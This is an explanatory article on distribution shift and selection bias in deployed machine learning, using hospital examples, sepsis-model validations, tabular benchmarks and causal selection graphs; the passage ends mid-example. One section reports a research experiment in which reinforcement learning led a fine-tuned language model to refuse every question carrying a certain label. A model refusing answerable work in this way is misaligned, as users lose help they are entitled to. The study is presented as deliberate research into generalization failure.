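# Distribution shift and selection bias in deployed machine learning: how they arise, how they are detected and how they are corrected

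## What changes between training and deployment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. Selection bias, a common cause, occurs when the chance that a case enters the training data depends on the characteristics of the case, so the data misrepresents the population. Both matter because companies, hospitals and public bodies test a model on data they already have, then apply it to people, places and years for which they have no data. Researchers have studied both for decades. The economist James Heckman published a correction for selected samples in 1979, and covariate shift, probably the most studied form of distribution shift, goes back to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

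Most predictive models in use come from supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input x (a patient's record, say) with a label y (whether the patient turned out to have the disease). A loss function attaches a penalty to every prediction. The simplest charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is just the error rate. Training searches for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

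(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation (ERM). What the developers actually want is a low expected loss over the cases still to come, which they cannot compute. So they hold back some labelled examples during training and measure the loss on those.

A model's score on held-out data predicts its performance in deployment only if the joint distribution P(X,Y), meaning how often each combination of input and label occurs, is the same in training and deployment (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*). In that case, the average loss on a large sample approaches the true expected loss. If the distributions differ, the held-out score still describes the source distribution, which the training data came from, but the model is now applied to a different target distribution.

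For example, a hospital model might err on 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 90% of patients in the training data are younger, the held-out error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If the hospital then installs the model in a clinic where half the patients are older, the error rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, although nothing about either group has changed. A larger held-out set from the original hospital would have estimated the 7.5% more precisely but given no warning of the increase.

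### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be written as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first form, P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) gives the label probabilities for a given input. In the second, P(Y) gives the class proportions, and P(X|Y) describes the inputs typical of each class. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that the first form suits problems in which the inputs cause the label, and the second suits problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. A hospital record contains both kinds of input, since age affects the risk of disease and the disease causes fever.

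The standard types of shift are defined by which factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, which is often called concept drift when it happens over time. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used one name for different things and different names for the same thing. Label shift is still also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift".

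We can illustrate all three with the hospital model by splitting 1,000 patients from the training population by age and disease. The figures are invented but are consistent with the error rates above.

| | Healthy | Sick | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 840 (35 errors) | 60 (10 errors) | 900 (45 errors) |
| Older | 60 (10 errors) | 40 (20 errors) | 100 (30 errors) |
| All | 900 (45 errors) | 100 (30 errors) | 1,000 (75 errors) |

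The move to the clinic is covariate shift because the mix of ages changes while the chance of being sick at each age stays the same, at 1 in 15 for younger patients and 2 in 5 for older ones. The share of sick patients rises from 10% to 23% only because more of the clinic's patients are older.

An outbreak would be an example of label shift. Suppose half of all patients are now sick, but the records within each group, sick and healthy, look the same as before. The model still misclassifies 30% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, so its overall error is again 17.5%. González and colleagues point out that P(Y|X) changes even though the disease is the same. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), so when the disease becomes more common overall, it also becomes more common among patients with any given record, unless that record already determined whether the patient was sick. A younger patient's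 chance of being sick, for example, rises from 7% to 39%. Researchers reserve the term "label shift" for cases like this, where the class proportions alone account for the change in P(Y|X).

To illustrate concept shift, suppose the hospital sees exactly the original patients but adopts a broader definition of the disease, under which 100 younger patients whom the model correctly classified as healthy now count as sick. The model's inputs and outputs are unchanged, but 175 of the 1,000 outputs are now wrong. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) cites two real cases. The criteria for sepsis were revised to use markers of organ dysfunction instead of markers of inflammation, which changed which patients carry the label. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and before then hospitals recorded cases as pneumonia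 or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 10% | 50% | 23% | 10% |
| Sick patients | 10% | 23% | 50% | 20% |
| Sick among the younger | 7% | 7% | 39% | 18% |
| Sick among the older | 40% | 40% | 86% | 40% |
| Older among the sick | 40% | 86% | 40% | 20% |
| Model's error | 7.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

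Real shifts seldom fit just one of these types. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a test suite for models that work on spreadsheet-like data, treats almost every real shift as an unknown mixture of all three, and Butler and colleagues consider joint shifts, in which both factors change at once, the more common case in healthcare. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had set joint shifts aside in 2012 because they considered them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. One reason shifts mix is that datasets omit variables, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) links to the prevalence of concept shift in tabular data. If the hospital does not record frailty, and the clinic's older patients are frailer, then the chance of disease given the record changes along with the age mix, even though the biology is the same in both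 places.

The type of a shift does not reveal its cause. Butler and colleagues give a fictional example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the training data, the usual remedy for covariate shift, but this helps little. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

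### How selection produces each type

Selection bias has an equally compact description. Let S = 1 for a case that enters the training data and S = 0 for a case that does not. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) writes the biased training distribution as P(X,Y|S=1), and Bayes' rule relates it to the population:

P(X,Y|S=1) = P(X,Y) × P(S=1|X,Y) / P(S=1).

Whether selection causes a shift depends on P(S=1|X,Y), the probability that a case with input X and label Y is included in the training data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues examine the different forms this probability can take. If it is the same for every case, the training data is a representative sample of the population and selection causes no shift.

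If a record's chance of being included in the archive depends only on the input, the result is covariate shift. Suppose the population of interest is the clinic's, which is half younger and half older patients, and the archive includes each younger patient with probability 0.9 and each older patient with probability 0.1. The archive is then 90% younger patients, but the disease rates within each age group are still correct. If the chance depends only on the label, the result is label shift. In the outbreak population, where half the people are sick, an archive that includes 90% of the healthy and 10% of the sick would have a disease rate of 10%.

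Selection on input and label together can produce any of the types of shift, including concept shift. In the example of 1,000 patients, the hospital might keep records of all 40 sick older patients but only half of the 60 healthy ones. Then 40 of the 70 older patients on file, or 57%, would be sick, compared with 40% of all older patients. If the hospital also kept a random 630 of its 900 younger patients, the archive would have exactly the right age mix but the wrong disease rate given age. A model fitted to that archive would overstate the risk for older patients, even though no one had changed the definition of the disease.

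Selection bias often has ordinary causes, such as researchers surveying the students who are easiest to reach or some sensors failing more often than others. Past decisions can also determine which data are available. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it approved, which is known as the selective labels problem. If a model made those approvals, its outputs affect its own later training data, creating a feedback loop. But selection can only remove cases from a population, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe, so it cannot explain training examples of a kind that never occurs in deployment.

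### Why the failures are silent

Conventional software often stops or raises a warning when it receives an input of the wrong type. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that machine learning systems instead "tend to fail silently", and that pipelines at the time rarely inspected incoming data for signs of shift. The failures are silent because a typical classifier has no output for an input unlike anything in its training data. It converts its internal scores into probabilities that sum to one across the classes. Whatever the input, some class comes out highest, and its probability serves as the model's confidence.

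In principle, a model's confidence could still give some warning of a shift. If the hospital model's probabilities were right for every kind of patient, its average confidence would fall as more older patients arrived, because the P(Y|X) it had learned would still hold. Under label or concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so even that model's probabilities would be outdated. Real models' probabilities are also less reliable on inputs that were rare or absent in training. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes of their categories that were missing from training. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets and by 7 to 13 on a fourth, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16. On the unseen subtypes, accuracy was between 30% and 70% and confidence was between 64% and 90%.

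That gap does the most damage where operators use confidence as a filter. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe deployed vision systems that automatically accept confident predictions and abstain on the rest, so they also accept errors made with high confidence. They trace part of the problem to the information lost when a network computes confidence. One network they study represents each image by 768 numbers and reduces them to a single confidence value. Around any given image, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave that value essentially unchanged. Adding a measure of distance from correctly classified training examples recovers some of the lost information, and the resulting score ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons. But the filter is most needed under shift, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025)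 found that the stronger the covariate shift, the worse abstention was at separating easy inputs from hard ones.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

Correct labels from deployment would expose all of these failures, but they often arrive late or not at all, so teams watch the inputs instead. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a shift in the data does not show how the model's performance has changed. If the clinic treated only younger patients, the age mix would also differ from training, but the error would drop to 5%.

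The reverse case is worse because the inputs keep exactly the same distribution after the definition of the disease changes, so no comparison of inputs, however large the sample, can detect the extra 100 errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which proposes a detector of harmful shift for a family of tabular-data models, lists concept shift as undetectable without labels.

Even a visible change in P(X) can be explained in more than one way. Suppose a monitor tracks only age and shows that 23% of patients are now older, up from 10%. If only the age mix has changed, the model's error is 0.77 × 5% + 0.23 × 30%, or about 11%. But the outbreak also produces 23% older patients, with an error of 17.5%. Recording more about each patient would rule out some explanations, but the ambiguity would remain. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues,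 2022) gives an example in which the source inputs form two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and the target inputs form the same curves in different proportions. Label shift and covariate shift can both explain this change, but they imply different error rates, so no method can estimate the error correctly under both.

Their general result is that, for an arbitrary classifier, the source distribution and the target inputs determine accuracy on the target only if they also determine the target's P(Y|X). They never do so without a further assumption, for instance that P(Y|X) has not changed (and every target input is also possible in the source), or that P(X|Y) has not changed. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) likewise concludes that, in its setting, data without target labels cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

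The ambiguity is a problem even for cautious systems, such as classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two targets with identical inputs, in which a certain class occurs either in one region of the input space or in two. A method without target labels must behave identically for both targets, so to cover that class reliably wherever it occurs, it has to return needlessly large sets for one of them. More unlabelled data does not help, but a modest number of labels can. In the hospital, checking the diagnoses of 400 randomly chosen patients would give an estimate of the error rate with a standard error of about two percentage points, enough to tell 11% from 17.5%.

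## How much performance models lose on new data

Researchers who collect labels from new settings have found losses ranging from about one percentage point of accuracy to most of a model's usefulness. One of the best-documented cases is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software, released the first version of its model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold.

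### A sepsis model in hospitals

Studies of such models usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When outside researchers tested version 1 on their own hospitals' patients, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

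The Epic sepsis model performed poorly at two public emergency departments in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits from 2023 in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). Within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, the alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases (their sensitivity), and only 7.6% of patients with an alert developed sepsis in that window. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert at some point in their stay, half got the alert after the sepsis had begun. The patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, and probably differed from those in Epic's development data. Epic had also used a different definition of sepsis. Covariate shift and concept shift may therefore both have contributed, but the study could not separate their effects.

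Epic released version 2 in 2022 and let hospitals fine-tune it, or continue training it, on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) in four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. For a fair comparison, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

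| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

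Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did better than version 1 at every site, and its AUCs were at least close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests. The sites still differed so much that if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. To explain the differences, Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital, and that Michigan and OHSU treat more complicated patients.

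A high AUC also did not guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but only one in five of its flagged encounters involved sepsis, because sepsis is rare there. If sepsis had been as common as at OHSU, and the model's sensitivity and false positive rate had stayed the same, about half would have. Even at the best site, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 alerts to catch one case in the following 12 hours.

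All four health systems had fine-tuned the model before using it, so these results do not show how well the original would have transferred. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay, the usual method, but 0.62 when they checked every prediction against what happened in the next eight hours. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The usual method gives better results because it takes a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. The AUC differed more between these two methods than it did between hospitals in the four-system study, so a comparison between an old site and a new one can mislead unless it uses the same method for both.

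### Benchmarks of natural shift

Researchers have also built benchmarks that compare a model's score on held-out data from its original source with its score on data from a new place, group or period. *WILDS* (2020) collects such datasets, many of them images or text, including wildlife photos from new cameras, tissue slides from a new hospital and satellite images from later years. It measures how much performance standard models trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) lose on the new data. It includes only datasets with large drops and leaves out other real shifts that did little harm, so its average drop would overstate the typical one.

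*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* has the same bias because it also includes only tasks with a statistically significant gap. Each of its 15 tasks holds out part of the population, such as one region or one type of school. Well-tuned boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees) lost a median of about 5 percentage points of accuracy, and less than 7 points on 11 of the 15 tasks.

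| Prediction | What differs in the new data | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Region | 1.3 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |

These results are for models available in 2023, but they are still useful for comparing kinds of shift because every task used the same tuning procedure. The four tasks whose class proportions changed most also had the four largest losses in performance. This is partly because of how the developers divided the data. If a model is trained on borrowers at one level of credit risk and tested on borrowers at another, the share who repay will change.

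Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined whether such losses came from changes in the inputs, P(X), or in the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X). Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census records, traffic accidents and taxi trips, and most of its shifts are between states or cities. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of source and target. In 87% of those pairs, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the fall.

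To divide a loss in this way, they compared the two places on inputs that both have. If an input x has frequency p(x) in the source and q(x) in the target, the method gives it a weight proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is large only if x is common in both. Let A be the model's average loss on this shared mix of inputs with the source's label probabilities, and let B be its average loss on the same inputs with the target's. Then

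target loss − source loss = (A − source loss) + (B − A) + (target loss − B).

The inputs are the same in A and B, so B − A measures the effect of the change in P(Y|X). The other two terms measure the effect of the change in inputs.

We can apply this to the hospital model, grouping patients by age. Its error rose by 10 points after the move to the clinic, and B − A is zero, so the change in inputs accounts for the whole rise. The error also rose by 10 points in the outbreak, which was pure label shift, but there B − A is 5.7 points. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), and B − A includes the effect of any such change, whatever its cause.

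TableShift and WhyShift appear to conflict on why models lose performance. On TableShift, losses rose with the change in class proportions (a correlation of about 0.7) and had no clear relation to concept shift, a change in P(Y|X). On WhyShift, concept shift was the main cause. Both findings can be true. WhyShift's method would attribute part of the effect of a label shift to P(Y|X), which may explain part of the difference. The benchmarks also use different tasks and divide the data differently.

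### Why missing variables change P(Y|X)

Let U be a variable that affects the label but is missing from the table, like the frailty that the hospital did not record. The label probabilities that a model can learn are then an average over U:

P(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X,U=u) P(U=u|X).

The first factor can be the same everywhere while the second varies from place to place.

The clearest example in WhyShift is a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. When Liu and colleagues trained it on Californians and tested it on Puerto Ricans, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. They attributed 89% of the fall to a change in P(Y|X). The data did not include how well each person spoke English. Adding that column raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1.

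Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that, among graduates with full-time jobs in both California and Puerto Rico, 80% of fluent English speakers earn more than $50,000, compared with 30% of everyone else. If 90% of these graduates are fluent in California and 20% are fluent in Puerto Rico, then 75% earn more than $50,000 in California and 40% do in Puerto Rico. A model without data on fluency has to make the same prediction for both groups, so it will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

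An omitted variable U is a hidden confounder if it affects both the inputs X and the label Y. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows why confounders produce mixed shifts. If U affects only the inputs, and the inputs determine the label probabilities, a change in U causes covariate shift. If U affects only the label, and the label determines the inputs, a change in U causes label shift. If U affects both directly, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once.

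Confounders can reverse the relationship a model estimates. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with the input within every environment, but the average of a hidden confounder differed between environments. A regression on the pooled data showed the outcome falling as the input rose. Adding a variable that carried information about the confounder improved predictions in new environments, much as adding the English column did for Puerto Rico.

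Images are less exposed to this problem. People usually label a photo by looking at it, so the photo contains nearly everything that determines the label. A census record, however, leaves out much of what determines whether a person moved house or has public health insurance.

If the source data lacks information the model needs, a few labelled examples from the target can supply some of it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested 7,650 shifts between US states. In the public insurance task, further training on 32 labelled people from the new state improved the score by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst cases.

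### Accuracy on the line

For many image tasks, a team that picks the best model on old data will also have the best one on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of many models on their original test data and on shifted data. When plotted against each other, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line. The pattern held across model designs, training settings and amounts of training data, on shifted versions of two standard image collections and on the wildlife and satellite datasets from WILDS.

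Where the linear relationship holds, improving accuracy on data like the training data also improves accuracy on the new data, although a gap usually remains. Researchers have since found a similar relationship for how often models agree with each other, which helps them estimate accuracy without labels. But Miller and colleagues also found that accuracy on the two kinds of data was less closely related in some cases, such as some artificial image corruptions and the tissue slides from a new hospital.

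In tabular data, the linear relationship between models' accuracy on old data and their accuracy on new data often fails to hold. Liu and colleagues trained 22 types of model, each with 200 settings, and fitted a line for each shift. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that accuracy on old data accounts for, so a value near 1 means the models lie close to the line.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss due to changed label probabilities | R² |
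|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
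| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The researchers created the first shift artificially, by changing the mix of ages within California. It reduced accuracy more than the move to Puerto Rico did, but models that were better on the old data were still generally better on the new data. In the move to Oregon, accuracy on the old data was almost useless for predicting accuracy on the new data. The type of shift doesn't fully determine how well old accuracy predicts new accuracy, since the taxi shift came entirely from P(Y|X) and still had an R² of 0.51 between the two. But both shifts that mainly changed the inputs had a higher R² than the other six.

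TableShift reported a more encouraging result, a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data. But that figure pools 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others for every model, on both old and new data. Those differences alone would create a correlation, even if accuracy on old data were a poor guide to the best model for any single task. The separate lines from WhyShift are therefore more useful to a team choosing a model for one new site.

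### Language models

The prompts that users send to language models also change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. They built 192 settings from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. In each setting, the training prompts came from an earlier period, a different group of users or a different place than the test prompts. They fine-tuned three small models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

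In each setting, one of these models and a copy of the same base model that had been trained on matching prompts answered the same 100 test prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer to each prompt was better. The mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This does not mean that its accuracy fell by 73%, because both answers in a comparison might have been good, or both bad.

The results behind the average also differ greatly by type of shift. When only time had passed, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest. Across user groups it lost 87% and won 2%, and across places it lost 88% and won 1%.

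The size of the shift does not explain this difference. By the study's main measure of similarity, prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods. The design of the comparison may matter more. In the tests over time, both models' training data covered the earlier months, and the matched model's also covered the later ones. In the tests across user groups, the two models' training data came from separate groups. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users often send variations of one template. They removed exact duplicates, but the matched model may still have trained on near-copies of some test prompts.

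The study does not show that large frontier models suffer similar losses. Its models had 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and each learned from at most 10,000 prompts, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, but that is a narrow range of sizes, and frontier developers train much larger models on far more varied requests. The results apply most directly to small models that a company tunes for a particular group of users, such as its customers, and then opens to others.

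Other research deliberately causes models to fail, to find out which failures are possible. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by a label, A or B. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

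Next they applied reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, using only questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions, since its accuracy on A was close to the 65% it had scored before any of this training. It scored zero on B because it now behaved like Alice, who refuses everything labelled B.

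A simple model of the training explains why. Suppose character i appears with probability wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training questions, and let r̄ be the average reward over all characters. If ηᵢ is the adjustable score that determines wᵢ, training changes it at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄).

Characters that earn more than average become more common, and the rest die out. The formula includes only rewards on the training questions, so a character's behaviour elsewhere does not affect whether it survives. A held-out test on questions labelled A would have shown only the improvement.

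The same thing happened with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. But Barzdukas and colleagues introduced the refusals themselves and do not claim that natural failures look like this. The experiments show that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere, but not how often ordinary training has this result.

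Another version of the experiment tested whether regular retraining would solve the problem. Each question carried a year from 2024 to 2027, and the model imitated three characters, who answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the second character dominant, and then training on 2026 questions made the third dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, because none of the characters answered them. But a developer who tested the model only on questions from the latest training year would have seen each update succeed.

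## How selection decides which cases and labels a model learns from

If an organisation's records leave out some of the cases it handles, a model trained on those records may be wrong about those cases from its first day in use, even in that organisation. Selection happens both when a case enters the data and when someone learns how the case turned out.

### Missing cases and missing labels

Some datasets leave out whole cases. A survey covers only people who agree to answer, and a hospital's archive covers only its own patients. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) gives examples from economics. One study used a sample of fatal crashes to measure how well seat belts and airbags work, so it omitted every crash that everyone survived. Police records of stops include only people whom officers decided to stop. If race affects that decision, the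 records can misrepresent how officers treat each racial group.

In other datasets every case is present, but only some have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this situation its name. In one of its examples, a judge decides which defendants to release on bail before trial, and nobody learns whether those who were detained would have returned for their court date.

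Many settings have both kinds of selection.

| Setting | Who is in the data | Whose outcome is known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | People the police arrested | Defendants released before trial | Missed court date or new arrest |
| Lending | People who applied | Approved borrowers | Default |
| Medical testing | People who sought care | Patients who had the test | Disease |
| Hiring | People who applied | People who got the job | Performance at work |
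| Tax fraud | People who filed a return | People the tax office audited | Fraud |

Missing labels are easier to notice than missing cases. A lender that keeps rejected applications knows how many outcomes it lacks and what those applications contained, but it may have no record of people who never applied. Because it has the approval decision for every application, it can train an ordinary model to predict which ones its staff will approve.

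Sometimes a missing label looks like a real one, a problem Chang and Wiens (2024) study in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. Researchers who build medical models often count untested patients as healthy. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women with certain symptoms have a heart condition, and doctors test 80% of the men but only 40% of the women. If testing within each sex is unrelated to who has the condition, the records will list 16% of the men and 8% of the women as sick. A model trained on these records may then recommend fewer tests for women, which would widen the gap in testing.

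Leaving out the untested patients removes this error. Whether the tested patients represent the rest depends on how doctors chose whom to test.

### Three selection graphs

From here on, S = 1 means that a case is in the training data and has a known outcome. Training on such cases estimates P(Y|X,S=1), but the developers want P(Y|X). To work out whether the two are equal, researchers include S in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

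| What selection depends on | Graph | Are the label probabilities right among selected cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded features | S ← X → Y | Yes |
| The outcome | X → Y → S | No |
| An unrecorded cause of the outcome, U | X → Y ← U → S | No |

Selection that depends only on recorded features causes covariate shift, which leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Chang and Wiens assume a graph of this kind, in which doctors decide whom to test based on the patient's recorded features and group, such as sex, and group has no effect of its own on the disease. A model trained only on tested patients could therefore learn the correct P(Y|X), given enough of them.

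Selection on the outcome is common in medicine, where researchers often recruit people who have a disease and compare them with a smaller share of the people who don't. Suppose half of the people with a certain record are sick, and 90% of the sick but only 10% of the healthy enter the data. Then 90% of the people in the data with that record are sick. The data would look the same if 90% of all people with that record were sick and people had entered at random, so no method can recover the true rate from the data alone, however much there is.

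Some comparisons remain correct when cases are selected by outcome. Suppose 200 of 1,000 smokers and 100 of 1,000 non-smokers have a disease, and a study includes all of the sick people and one in ten of the healthy people. In the study, 71% of smokers and 53% of non-smokers are sick, compared with true rates of 20% and 10%. The odds of disease (sick people divided by healthy people) are ten times too high in both groups, so the ratio between the two groups' odds is still correct, at 2.25. This ratio shows that smokers are at greater risk, but a model needs more information to predict a patient's actual risk.

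Heckman's original problem was to estimate what determined women's wages, using data on 2,253 working women interviewed in 1967. A woman appears in such data only if she can get a wage higher than the lowest she would accept. If unrecorded traits affect both that minimum and her wage, working women's wages are a poor guide to what other women with the same education and experience would earn. Bail has a similar problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how the judge may set an amount that the defendant must then pay, so release can depend on the defendant's money as well as on what the judge noticed in court.

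### When selected data is enough

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) turned these examples into a general rule in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*. They call P(Y|X) recoverable if any two populations that fit the graph and produce the same selected data must also have the same P(Y|X). They proved that it is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if Y is independent of S given X:

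P(Y|X,S=1) = P(Y|X).

If the condition holds, the selected data is enough to determine the label probabilities. The harder part of the proof shows that, for every graph in which the condition fails, two populations can produce identical selected data but have different label probabilities, like the two in the disease example.

The rule also covers cases that are easy to miss. Suppose a tutoring company uses its customers' records to predict university grades from an entrance test score. Tutoring raises the score, and so does aptitude, but only aptitude affects later grades. The graph contains the path

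S ← tutoring → score ← aptitude → grades.

Suppose a tutoring company trains a model on its customers to predict students' grades from their test scores, and nothing affects both who gets tutoring and what grades they get. Among students with the same score, those who had tutoring needed less aptitude to reach it, so they will tend to get lower grades than the others. The model would therefore underestimate the grades of students who weren't tutored.

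Random assignment does not solve the problem either. Bareinboim and colleagues mention studies of job training in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often. If researchers assigned the training by coin toss, the trained and untrained groups would be comparable at the start, but the average of the reported earnings would still be too high.

The rule's main weakness is that someone has to supply the graph, and the selected data can seldom confirm it. A developer who says that selection depends only on recorded features is therefore relying on knowledge of how people made the decisions. If P(Y|X) is not recoverable under the graph that this knowledge supports, the developer needs stronger assumptions or more data. Heckman made stronger assumptions, including that the relationships were linear and the unrecorded factors were normally distributed.

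More data helps if it includes a variable C that accounts for the link between selection and outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues showed that if Y is independent of S given X and C, then

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X,C=c,S=1) P(C=c|X).

The selected cases provide the first factor. The second must come from unselected data, such as a census, but that data need not include the outcome. A lender's own file of applications may be enough, a possibility that Hafer and Marx (2025) include in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*.

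### What the loan officer knows

Suppose 1,000 people with identical recorded features apply for a loan. Half have stable jobs, and 5% of them would default. The other half have unstable jobs, and 25% of them would default. The loan officer learns about the jobs in conversation but doesn't record them, and approves only the applicants with stable jobs.

| | Applicants | Approved | Would default | Defaults on record |
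|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 500 | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Unstable job | 500 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
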